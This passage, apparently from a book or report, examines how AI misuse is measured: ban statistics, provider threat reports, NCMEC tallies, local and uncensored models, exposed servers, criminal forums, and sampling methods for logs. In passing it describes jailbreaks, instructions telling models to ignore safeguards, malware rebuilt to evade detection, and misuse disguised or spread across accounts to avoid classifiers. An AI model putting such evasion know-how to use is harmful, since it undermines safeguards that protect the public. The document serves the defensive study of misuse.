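Quetelet's relation for recorded crime also holds for bans, if we ignore mistaken ones. The number of bans depends on how many accounts misuse the service and what share of them the provider catches. Suppose 100,000 accounts misuse a service in one year and the provider catches 1% of them, so it bans 1,000. The next year, the number of accounts misusing the service falls by 20% to 80,000, but a better classifier catches 2% of them, so bans rise by 60% to 1,600.

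Multiplying the two changes gives 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Quetelet's assumption of a steady share is especially risky here, because a provider works to raise its catch rate and can change it suddenly by replacing a classifier.

The provider could separate the two effects by running the old classifier alongside the new one for a while, as the Bureau of Justice Statistics did with its old and new questionnaires in 2024. In the example, the old classifier would have caught 800 accounts in the second year, revealing the fall in misuse. This works only if misusers haven't learned to avoid the old classifier.

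### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its investigators' work. The team summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

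Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts (67.3%) used Claude to prepare for an attack, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into.

Guru and colleagues say that the accounts are "just a subset of those we investigated and banned", chosen because there was enough detail to map them. They don't say how many accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, so the subset's share of the total is unknown. Choosing accounts for detail probably favours people who used the model heavily or carelessly. It may also help explain why 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, since an agent that runs commands leaves a more detailed record than a few questions in a chat window.

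The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on factors related to the person, such as clear intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection. Up to 35 depend on how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 on actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

Guru and colleagues accept that "improved threat detection techniques may have contributed" to this rise, but they don't estimate how much. Between the two halves, the odds of a medium or higher score rose from 0.50 to 1.28, a factor of about 2.5. By the odds formula for public collections, if the true mix of attackers stayed the same, a riskier account's chance of entering the dataset, relative to a low-risk account's, must have become about 2.5 times as high. That would be a big change in six months,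 though not impossible for a company that was building new detectors. A smaller change would explain part of the rise. For example, if the relative chance went up by half, and the 33.5% share for the first half was accurate, the true share rose to 46% in the second.

Investigators might also have learned more about each account, which would tend to raise its score, because evidence of intent and impact earns points. The cutoff between low and medium falls in the middle of the group, where many accounts presumably have similar scores, so a few extra points could move many of them from low to medium. But the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and that number should have gone up if investigators had simply been writing fuller summaries.

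Guru and colleagues also point to a shift in what attackers asked for. Requests to list the user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, for example, while phishing requests fell by 8.6%. These shifts are some evidence of a real change, but they are small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts, and they come from the same selected cases. Some of that rise is probably real, but the published data can't establish how much.

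The rise was nearly all from low to medium, judging by an earlier version of the analysis that appeared in the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches. That version used 11 months of data, covered 793 actors and rated fewer than 1% of them high or critical, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026). The rise therefore does not mean that most of the attackers had become highly dangerous.

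The catalogue of techniques also limits the results. All 13,873 actions the team recorded fit one of its categories, but it has no entry for how actors get an AI agent to carry out the stages of an attack one after another. Guru and colleagues say this is what sets the most dangerous actors apart. The only actor they describe that has the maximum score, a state-sponsored spying group that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors did. The crime survey for England and Wales had a similar gap before it asked about fraud.

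### How companies choose the cases they publish

Threat reports describe a few investigations in depth. Anthropic's September 2026 report draws its cases, including the dating-app studio, from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from cyberattacks to biology. Anthropic picks notable cases rather than typical ones, so fraud that repeats last year's method is unlikely to appear, however common it is.

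OpenAI often builds a report around one theme or one operation. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covered a cluster that promoted a supposed expert institute, and an October report covered Russian and Iranian operations that hid behind false identities and organisations. OpenAI may have published three reports on covert propaganda in five months because it considers propaganda more important to expose than fraud, so the number of reports doesn't show that propaganda is more common.

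Google draws on more sources than a company that relies on its own chatbot's logs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses evidence from the use of Google's Gemini model, its researchers' own searches, and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that organisations call in after a break-in. Some cases therefore start with a victim. The sample still leans towards organisations that noticed an attack and could pay for help. The November edition also covers the misuse of other companies' AI tools.

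One provider may see only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) acknowledges that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and that the people behind it may use different AI models at different points.

The operators of the Russian operation in the October report mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to produce the propaganda itself, so a test set made from their prompts would consist largely of requests for internal reports. The operators also controlled a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what it published seemed to be original work by local employees, who apparently didn't know that they were working for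 Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

### Why some misuse goes unflagged

Misuse involving office paperwork is hard to flag because thousands of honest users send similar requests. Suppose a million people ask for help with business letters and 100 of them are fraudsters. A classifier that catches half of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 50,000 people to find 50. No provider could review all of these accounts carefully, and banning them automatically would drive away customers. So the provider sets a stricter threshold and catches fewer fraudsters.

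Misuse spread over many accounts can be hard to detect because each account may look unremarkable, and the pattern appears only when somebody connects them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that, according to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day. Anthropic regards the activity as covert copying of its model, which is misuse in the sense of breaking the rules.

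Sometimes the account belongs to an honest customer. In the September report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it in further attacks for about three weeks. Their requests would have appeared in the records as the victim's own.

Detected cases were found despite such difficulties, so they can't show how many others went undetected. Two providers could learn something about what each misses by comparing their ban lists.

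### A million reports from one company

Official tallies combine what many companies detect, and a change at one company can change the total. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and from technology companies. US law requires American companies to report it when they become aware of it on their services. Since 2023, NCMEC has counted the reports that involve generative AI.

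| Year | AI-related reports |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 1.5 million |
| 2025, without Amazon's scan of training data | about 400,000 |

The 2025 total is 22 times the 2024 total, but about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and concerned possible abuse images in data for training AI models, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Amazon had collected the files from the public web and scanned them before training, so its reports are not evidence that anyone used AI to make such images.

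Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 abuse-image reports from the scan and found that 99.60% were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671.

The public had meanwhile misunderstood the reports. In her January 2026 *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies AI-generated abuse material, traced the confusion to the reporting form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for newly generated images, for text prompts for such images, and for old images they had found in training data. In July 2025 the *New York Times* wrote that there had been 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. The press release for a Senate bill then cited the article. The misunderstanding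 lasted until Bloomberg published Amazon's explanation six months later.

Without the reports from Amazon's scan, the 2025 total is still about six times the 2024 total. Some of that increase is probably real, since NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports about people who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse material. But the comparison is imperfect, because the 2024 total may include some of the 30,759 reports that Pfefferkorn notes Amazon's AI division filed that year.

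A new law had a similar effect on other parts of the tally. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of child sex trafficking by 323%, after the REPORT Act of 2024 began requiring companies to report both. NCMEC considers the new trafficking figures more realistic. That seems right, so the increase is weak evidence that trafficking itself grew. Just over 300 companies filed reports in 2025, and five of them filed more than three-quarters of all company reports.

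### When old flags guide the search

Amazon's scan inflated the record once, but a distortion can last longer when people use the record to decide where to look next. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated this for predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to choose where officers patrol. They ran one such algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Estimates based on a national survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly widely across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, mostly poor and largely non-white. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods.

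Lum and Isaac then simulated what would happen if the extra patrols led officers to record 20% more crime in the places they were sent to because of earlier records. When they added the new records, the algorithm's predictions for those places rose further above those for the rest of the city.

A provider could fall into the same loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 blunt and 1,000 disguised attempts at misuse every year. At first, the classifier catches 20% of the blunt attempts and 5% of the disguised ones. Each year, the provider's engineers work on whichever kind produced more flags and raise its catch rate by 20 percentage points.

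| Year | Blunt attempts flagged | Disguised attempts flagged | Blunt share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| 2 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 3 | 600 | 50 | 92% |

Blunt attempts make up half of the misuse every year, but they would make up 92% of a test set drawn from the third year's flags. If the engineers instead divided their effort in proportion to the flags, the blunt share would stay at 80%, so the distortion would stop growing but would not be corrected. Developers who trained a model to refuse the flagged prompts could see its score rise every year without learning anything about the disguised attempts that make up the other half of the misuse.

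In practice, some things work against the loop. Catching more blunt attempts gets progressively harder, so engineers have reason to work on something else, and tips from victims or other companies bring in cases that no classifier flagged. But users also adapt, and if people whose blunt requests fail learn to disguise them, real misuse moves away from the test set as the classifier improves.

There is good evidence that earlier detections guide later ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC, and 12,614 of them (84%) came from matching files against a list of known abuse material. A classifier that looks for new material produced 2,018. Matching is reliable and takes little compute, but it can only find images that somebody has already identified.

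Guru and colleagues document a more complete version of the loop. Their risk scores rely partly on Anthropic's classifiers, and the company used the results to expand its classifiers and other detectors. The changes targeted techniques associated with high risk rather than the most common ones, which avoided the crudest mistake. But all of the evidence about high-risk techniques comes from accounts that Anthropic had already caught.

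Some test sets also start from earlier flags or failures, including Zheng and colleagues' small safety benchmark and OpenAI's challenging prompts.

There seems to be no evidence that the mix of detected misuse narrows over time. Lum and Isaac compared police records with a drug survey. A provider would need a similar independent estimate of the mix of misuse, perhaps from a random sample of its logs, and would have to compare it with the flags over several rounds of updates. No provider appears to have published such a comparison, so for AI the loop is a plausible risk of unknown size.

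### What an investigated case can show

Defenders of threat reports can answer that a case provides information that a million collected prompts don't. Investigators can connect accounts, read whole conversations and compare them with evidence from outside the service. They may learn who the user was, what the user wanted and what happened next, and so be able to tell the poisoner from the nurse and the novelist in the earlier example.

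The September report has several such cases. One group of suspected Russian spies used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware if they had. A security tester could also ask for a program to be changed so that a scanner no longer flags it. But Anthropic found more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, and the group stole over 300,000 national identity records in one break-in at a North African government agency. In another case, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and put it on a public website to force a ransom payment.

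This is a strong argument for using cases to decide what a test set should cover. Testers who know that spies have used a model this way can write or collect prompts for each stage of the operation, including the stages that look harmless. They will also have some idea of the harm a failure could do. But cases chosen for novelty don't show what share of misuse each kind makes up, and the formula for expected harm also includes those shares.

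Investigations don't always establish intent either. The Next Web reports that in five of the September cases, working scientists used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic did not assert that they meant any harm. One wanted help applying for a grant to alter a virus at a military institute. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence and co-wrote the 832-account study, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

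The effects of misuse can also continue where the provider no longer sees them. In another of the September cases, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished system because it ran on local AI models on its operators' premises.

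## Misuse outside the providers' logs

The operators of the surveillance system in Mali run their models locally, so no AI company has logs of what they do with them. Even a well-drawn sample of a provider's logs therefore can't include that use. This is coverage error, like the crime survey's omission of care homes and prisons.

Weighting can correct for selection bias if researchers know each item's chance of selection. But it cannot account for the letters that a scammer writes with an open-weight model on his own computer, because those letters have no chance of reaching a test set.

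Whether a gap counts as coverage error depends on the population the sample should represent. A developer studying only how its own product behaves can leave out a rival's customers. If the population is all misuse of AI, omitting them is a coverage error, although the rival at least has their conversations. OpenAI likewise holds some of the traffic that its forecasting studies left out, such as use through the API. With open-weight models, often only the user has a record. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (2026), a report by a security company's research arm, compares released models to ordinary software files. People can copy the models, retrain them and build them into products the original developer will never see.

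### Whether misusers move elsewhere

Criminologists call it displacement when a security measure leads offenders to offend elsewhere or in another way, as when a better lock on one car sends the thief to the next. Research suggests that displacement is usually incomplete. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention measures such as locks, lighting and cameras. They found displacement in 26% of the 574 cases they could examine for it. In 27%, crime also fell in places or for offences that the measure had not targeted. Where crime did move, the increase was usually smaller than the reduction.

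Offenders can often move more easily online than offline, where a burglar, for example, has to learn a new neighbourhood. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni found that after an international police operation closed several online drug markets in 2014, traders adapted and the operation's effect soon faded.

Two studies of criminal forums suggest that users can easily switch to local AI models, which providers can't log, but that these models work less well. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, found that forum members liked local models because nobody could monitor them and they refused less, but thought them much weaker than commercial ones. One member wrote that a home computer would never give even 1% of the speed, power and depth of a commercial model. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found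 that jailbreaks for the main chatbots had become hard to find by late 2024 and usually worked for a week at most. Members turned to sharing jailbreaks for offline models, which are never patched but are slower and less capable.

Some people will accept a weaker model, and others will give up, go back to ready-made scripts, or open another account with the same provider. Nobody appears to have measured how many do each. Even if only some switch models, that can badly distort what the provider sees. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has 1,000 misuse attempts a month, 200 of them fraud, and new safeguards drive away 600 of the 1,000. All the fraudsters who leave switch to local models, but only a third of the others who leave do.

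| | Before | After, on the service | After, on local models | After, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 200 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Other misuse | 800 | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Fraud's share | 20% | 12.5% | 50% | 29% |

Misuse fell by 30% and the amount of fraud stayed the same, but the provider's logs would show a 60% fall in misuse, with fraud making up a smaller share of it.

### Uncensored models

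Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted language models that lack the usual safeguards. They collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored". Testing them all would have taken too long, so the researchers trained a program to classify each model from its description and the models it was built from. For example, a model made by training an uncensored model on toxic text is probably uncensored itself. The program classified 11,598 models as lacking the usual safeguards. The researchers then put 55 harmful questions to each of 84 of these models, which on average answered 69% without a refusal. Another 22 models with safeguards answered 23% on average.

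About three-quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies of others, made to run on cheaper hardware. There are therefore far fewer distinct models, but still enough that someone banned by a provider can easily find a replacement.

Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each, but the most popular ones are general-purpose models that their developers released without safeguards. Mistral-7B-v0.1 leads with almost 20 million downloads, and many programmers build ordinary products on it. GPT-J-6B, which the criminal chatbot WormGPT reportedly ran on, has 5.9 million, but the count doesn't distinguish downloads by WormGPT's makers from downloads by students.

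Downloads are also a poor measure of how much people use a model. An automated test may download the same file every night, while a person may download it once and use it for years. One copy can serve thousands of people. For example, Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users, ran on two open models that it had renamed.

Lin and colleagues came closer to actual use by looking for applications built on these models. They found 229 on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and judged that 14 were for malicious services, all of them explicit or offensive role-play and storytelling. Among 52 web applications, 37 offered explicit role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse, but erotica about adults would at most break a provider's rules. Fraud isn't among the categories, perhaps because a scammer who wants a letter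 translated doesn't need a special application.

### Servers open to the internet

Many people who run their own models use Ollama, a free program with no built-in password protection. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet for servers left open this way almost every day for a year, up to February 2026, and found them at 152,137 addresses.

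That total covers the whole year. On an average day about 13,250 servers were open, and 26% of the addresses appeared on only one day. The most common model has only 135 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Xu and colleagues sent no prompts to the servers and saw no one else's, so they observed no misuse.

The scan probably also misses most people who misuse models on their own computers. A scammer who runs Ollama at home has no reason to open it to strangers, and the scan can't detect it unless he does. The 152,137 addresses are therefore better evidence that people configure Ollama carelessly than that they use it for crime.

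In a separate 293-day scan, SentinelLABS found 175,108 servers. At least 201 (about one in 870) had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is higher, because the researchers could see only the instructions that servers disclosed. They also point out that strangers can use an open server for spam or phishing at no cost, while its owner pays for the electricity.

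Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, set up four decoy servers that imitated Ollama and recorded what strangers sent to them. Over 84 days, from June to September 2026, visitors sent 56,063 requests that would normally go to a model. More than half were arithmetic questions such as seven times eight, probably sent to check whether a model was there. Only 19 asked for something plainly harmful, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

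This is weak evidence that people rarely misuse open servers, because the decoys had no model behind them. Two gave the same fixed reply to everything, and the other two could do little more than solve simple sums and repeat words on request. A visitor who wanted 10,000 phishing messages would have noticed that something was wrong and left. Some visitors seemed to want an unrestricted model, since the decoys received 501 requests to download models with the ability to refuse removed. Elzer and colleagues suggest that later studies could put a small real model behind the decoy.

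### What criminals discuss on forums

People who post on forums may never appear in a provider's logs. Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "model", and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025.

A language model then sorted the threads and put 97.3% of them under "other". That category could still include threads about using AI for crime, because the model's task was to find threads about "vibe coding" and "vibe hacking", in which people describe what they want and an AI writes the software or attack tool. The researchers say other uses of AI were far more common on the forums, and the sorting missed them. About a fifth of the threads the model did pick out were irrelevant.

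Reading the threads gives better evidence. Two of the researchers analysed about 3,200, including random samples, and one also read more than 20,000 others. They found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it had changed cybercrime. Beginners did better with ready-made scripts than with chatbots, while experienced programmers saved some time on routine code. Chatbots sold specially for crime mostly disappointed their users. AI had made the most difference in schemes that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

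Dupont and colleagues studied more exclusive forums, using a security company's data on 21 of them, some of which admit members only by invitation or after vetting. A search for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025 returned 12,707 threads, of which the researchers kept 163. They deliberately left out several kinds of thread, including those about making sexual images of people without their consent, so the ratio doesn't measure how rare AI crime is. They concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of experiment and curiosity. Of the 61 threads that discussed legal AI products, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, more than any other product, so many of the people on these forums probably appear in some provider's logs.

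### Little use, or little talk?

The findings of both studies could mean that criminals had gained little from AI by 2025, or that those who had gained a lot kept quiet about it.

Hughes and colleagues think the gains were probably small. They argue that forum members earn money and status by selling what works, so a good method should produce guides, products and customers. Members traded detailed advice about filling websites with AI text, for example, but the researchers found no comparable market for AI tools that run botnets or ransomware.

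A lack of discussion among offenders is weaker evidence that AI doesn't help them if successful users would be unlikely to talk. Let t be the probability that, if AI did help a group of offenders, researchers would have found them discussing it. Finding no such discussion multiplies the odds that AI helps the group by 1 − t. For amateurs who like to show off, t might be 80%, so if the odds start even, the probability that AI helps them drops from 50% to 17%. For a closed gang with t at 10%, it drops only to 47%.

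There are good reasons to think t is low for serious offenders. Dupont and colleagues warn that members may hold back their most valuable knowledge, to keep an advantage or avoid the police. One member advised others to treat every chat with an AI as if they were in a police station. Hughes and colleagues studied only forums that anyone can join, and they say their data offer little direct insight into the use of AI in corporate and consumer fraud. Members can also stop discussing a method because they have mastered it, which the researchers think may be why threads about AI-written articles peaked early and then declined.

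The capable operators in provider reports have a low t. The suspected Russian spies who targeted more than 20 organisations had no obvious reason to discuss their methods on a hacking forum, and neither did the studio that ran thousands of fake dating personas. Anthropic also disrupted these operations between December 2025 and August 2026, when the forum data had ended or were about to end, and models had improved by then. But these are notable cases, so they don't show that skilled misuse is common.

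The most likely explanation is that the forum studies and the providers describe different people. The studies are good evidence that AI had not turned amateurs into capable hackers by the end of 2025, but weak evidence about organised fraud and espionage. They also can't show what share of misuse takes place outside the providers' logs.

### Bounds on the unseen part

It is still possible to work out how wrong the logs could be. Let e be the share of all misuse that happens outside the logged services, s_in fraud's share of the misuse inside them, and s_out its share of the misuse outside. Fraud's overall share is then

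s = (1 − e)·s_in + e·s_out.

Suppose fraud is 20% of misuse on the logged services, and 40% of all misuse happens elsewhere. Fraud on the logged services is then 0.6 × 20% = 12% of all misuse. Fraud's share of the misuse elsewhere is unknown, so fraud there could add anywhere from 0 to 40 percentage points. Fraud's overall share is therefore between 12% and 52%. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for missing data.

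The width of the range always equals e. Reading ten times as many logged conversations would make the 20% more precise, but the range would still be 40 points wide.

The calculation assumes nothing about the kinds of unseen misuse, but it depends on the amount. The 40% is only an example, and neither the downloads nor the open servers provide a real figure. The next table shows the range for three values of e. The last column adds the assumption that fraud's share outside the logs is between half and twice its share inside them, or 10% to 40%.

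| Share of misuse outside the logs | Fraud's overall share, no assumption | With the added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% to 28% | 19% to 22% |
| 40% | 12% to 52% | 16% to 28% |
| 70% | 6% to 76% | 13% to 34% |

The added assumption narrows the range a lot, but little evidence supports it. The applications that Lin and colleagues found suggest that uncensored models are used mostly for sexual role-play, which would make fraud's share lower outside the logs than inside. But the forum members' fear of monitoring suggests that careful criminals prefer local models, which could make fraud's share higher outside the logs.

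A range of 12% to 52% can be too wide for a practical decision. Suppose a developer wants to release either X or Y, the two models from the earlier example, for anyone to download, and expects it to face the overall mix of misuse. That example included only fraud and crude sexual requests, and X failed less often than Y when fraud made up less than 40% of attempts, but more often when fraud made up more. Since 40% lies inside the range, the developer can't determine from the logs which model is safer to release.

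The harm done by misuse outside the logs is even harder to bound than its share of all misuse, which at least can't exceed 100%. There is no similar limit on how much money one unseen fraud can take. Even if the developer knew that only 1% of misuse happened outside the logs, that 1% could do more damage than the other 99%.

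## Sampling and measuring rare misuse in provider logs

A provider can get much better estimates than such bounds for its own logs. It can draw a random sample of conversations, have people read them, and calculate the estimate's likely error. The main obstacle is that misuse is rare, so nearly everything in a random sample will be harmless, and a handful of cases or labelling mistakes can determine the result.

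### When reviewers find nothing

If misuse makes up a share p of all conversations, the chance that reviewers find none in n randomly chosen conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, so when reviewers find no misuse, statisticians take 3/n as the 95% upper limit on p. They call this shortcut the rule of three.

If reviewers find no misuse in a random sample of 10,000 conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the misuse rate is about 0.03%. On a service with 10 million conversations a month, up to 3,000 could still be misuse. To lower that limit to 100 a month, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding any misuse.

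An estimate based on a few cases is also very uncertain. Before the American midterm elections, Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of conversations contained requests that broke the company's election rules. That is about five conversations, or fewer if the percentage refers only to American users. With five cases, the 95% range runs from about 0.0006% to 0.005%.

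Such a figure can also go out of date quickly. About 0.51% of conversations in the October sample were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share in the United States was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Anthropic says there that misuse "remained rare", which is plausible, but if it grew in proportion to election conversations, it was about ten times as common on Election Day as in October.

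### Using a classifier to decide where to look

A provider can learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling in two stages. A classifier first scores every conversation, and reviewers then read random samples of both the high-scoring conversations and the rest.

| | High-scoring | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50,000 | 9,950,000 |
| Conversations that reviewers read | 1,000 | 10,000 |
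| Misuse they found | 400 | 2 |
| Estimated misuse in the group | 20,000 | 1,990 |
| 95% range | 18,500 to 21,500 | 240 to 7,200 |

The estimate for each group is its size multiplied by the share of misuse in its sample. These estimates add up to about 22,000 misuse conversations, or 0.22% of the total, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 27,000. If the reviewers had read 11,000 conversations drawn from the whole service, they would have found about 24 cases, and the range would have been 14,000 to 32,000.

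*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for the reports that European law requires from online platforms. It points out that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because a person makes the final decision about every sampled item. If the classifier gives low scores to all polite scam letters, reviewers can still find them in the sample of low-scoring items.

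They won't find many, however. In the example, the estimate that the classifier missed 1,990 conversations is based on only two that reviewers found, and the true number could be anywhere from 240 to 7,200. The classifier may therefore be catching anywhere from 74% to 99% of the misuse. Reading another 10,000 high-scoring conversations would not narrow the range for missed misuse. If reviewers instead read another 10,000 lower-scoring conversations and found two more cases, that range would narrow to between 540 and 5,100.

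Review teams have good reason to read mostly high-scoring conversations, since their daily work is to handle flags. If this provider's reviewers had read 10,000 high-scoring conversations and only 1,000 of the rest, they would most likely have found no misuse among the 1,000. By the rule of three, the classifier could then have missed up to 30,000 cases, more than it caught.

Neyman's work on sampling also implies that, for a given amount of reading, the estimated total is most precise when each group's sample is proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of conversations in the group and p is the share that are misuse. In the example, about 85% of the reading should go to conversations the classifier did not flag.

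In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this sort that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run every day for over a year. An item's chance of selection rises with its risk score and number of views, and a small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. A language model labels each sampled item, which counts toward the prevalence estimate in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

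Because the risk scores affect only the sampling, the prevalence estimate stays comparable when Pinterest changes its thresholds for removing content, unlike a count of removals or bans. Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with user reports that Pinterest had confirmed. But Pinterest keeps the absolute rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can learn how it measures prevalence but not how common those violations are.

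### Correcting for classifier error

A provider that wants to avoid most of the reading can let a classifier label every conversation and then correct the total for its known error rates. Sensitivity is the share of misuse that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged. The correction, which comes from medical screening, is

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

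Suppose 0.1% of conversations are misuse, and the classifier has 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are misuse, and the classifier flags 80 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones. It therefore flags about 0.58% of all conversations, and about one in seven of those flags is correct. The formula recovers the true rate of 0.1% from the 0.58%, as long as the provider knows both error rates exactly.

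The next table shows what happens if the provider is slightly wrong about specificity.

| Specificity the provider believes | Corrected estimate of misuse |
|---|---|
| 99.55% | 0.16% |
| 99.50% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 99.45% | 0.04% |
| 99.40% | −0.03% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the assumed false positive rate changes the estimate by more than half, and an error of 0.1 points can make it negative. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less. If the provider assumes a sensitivity of 60% instead of 80%, the estimate rises only to 0.13%.

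Measuring specificity to within 0.05 percentage points would require people to label about 76,000 harmless conversations. A provider that can label that many hardly needs the correction, because a random sample of the same size would contain about 76 cases of misuse, enough for a direct estimate.

Dobi and colleagues give a similar warning about using language models to label content. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule, and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling model mainly to avoid false alarms, and its staff check any sudden rise before trusting it. The same problem could affect Anthropic's election figure. If its tool wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 100,000 as a violation, those errors alone would produce about half of the five cases.

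Another reason sensitivity is hard to measure is that engineers need known examples of misuse to test a classifier on, and an earlier classifier may have caught most of the examples they have. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of blunt misuse and 10% of disguised misuse, and the two are equally common. Its true sensitivity is 45%. If engineers test it only on blunt examples and use 80% in the formula, the corrected estimate will be slightly more than half the true figure. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing their test examples at random, in the same way as the main sample.

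Reviewers make mistakes too. In the two-stage example, if they wrongly labelled one in 5,000 harmless conversations as misuse, that would account for both cases they found among the rest. A second reader can easily check those two conversations, but checking the other 9,998 for missed misuse is much harder.

### Sampling conversations or users

All of these estimates depend on judging each conversation by itself. The romance-scam gang from the earlier example had 600 conversations on 20 accounts, nearly all of them translations and greetings. If the provider samples one conversation in 1,000, it has a 45% chance of drawing at least one of the gang's. But the reviewer will most likely see a translated "good morning" and pass it as harmless.

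Alternatively, the provider could sample one account in 1,000 and have reviewers read everything in it. A reviewer who read thirty of the gang's conversations in a row would probably recognize the fraud, but the chance of drawing any of the gang's 20 accounts is only 2%.

Combining conversation sampling with account sampling works better for finding heavy misusers. The provider draws conversations at random and lets reviewers read the rest of the account behind each one. A heavy misuser is as likely to be drawn as in a sample of conversations alone, and the reviewer sees enough of the account to recognise the misuse. An account with 30 conversations is about 30 times as likely to be drawn as an account with one, so to estimate the share of accounts involved in misuse, the provider has to weight each account by one over its number of conversations.

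Reading whole accounts has a statistical cost, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If reviewers read m conversations from each account, and ρ is the correlation between conversations from the same account, the variance of the estimated share of conversations grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten conversations per account and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so reading 10,000 conversations from 1,000 accounts gives about as much information as reading 1,800 conversations drawn separately. Reading a person's whole history also intrudes more on privacy, because it reveals more than one exchange would. A reviewer with one of the gang's accounts open still has no way to know about the other 19.

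### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a tool that can find patterns across accounts without people having to read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings into clusters.
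3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes any cluster whose description contains private information.
5. Analysts explore the clusters and can compare them with the labels from Anthropic's existing classifiers.

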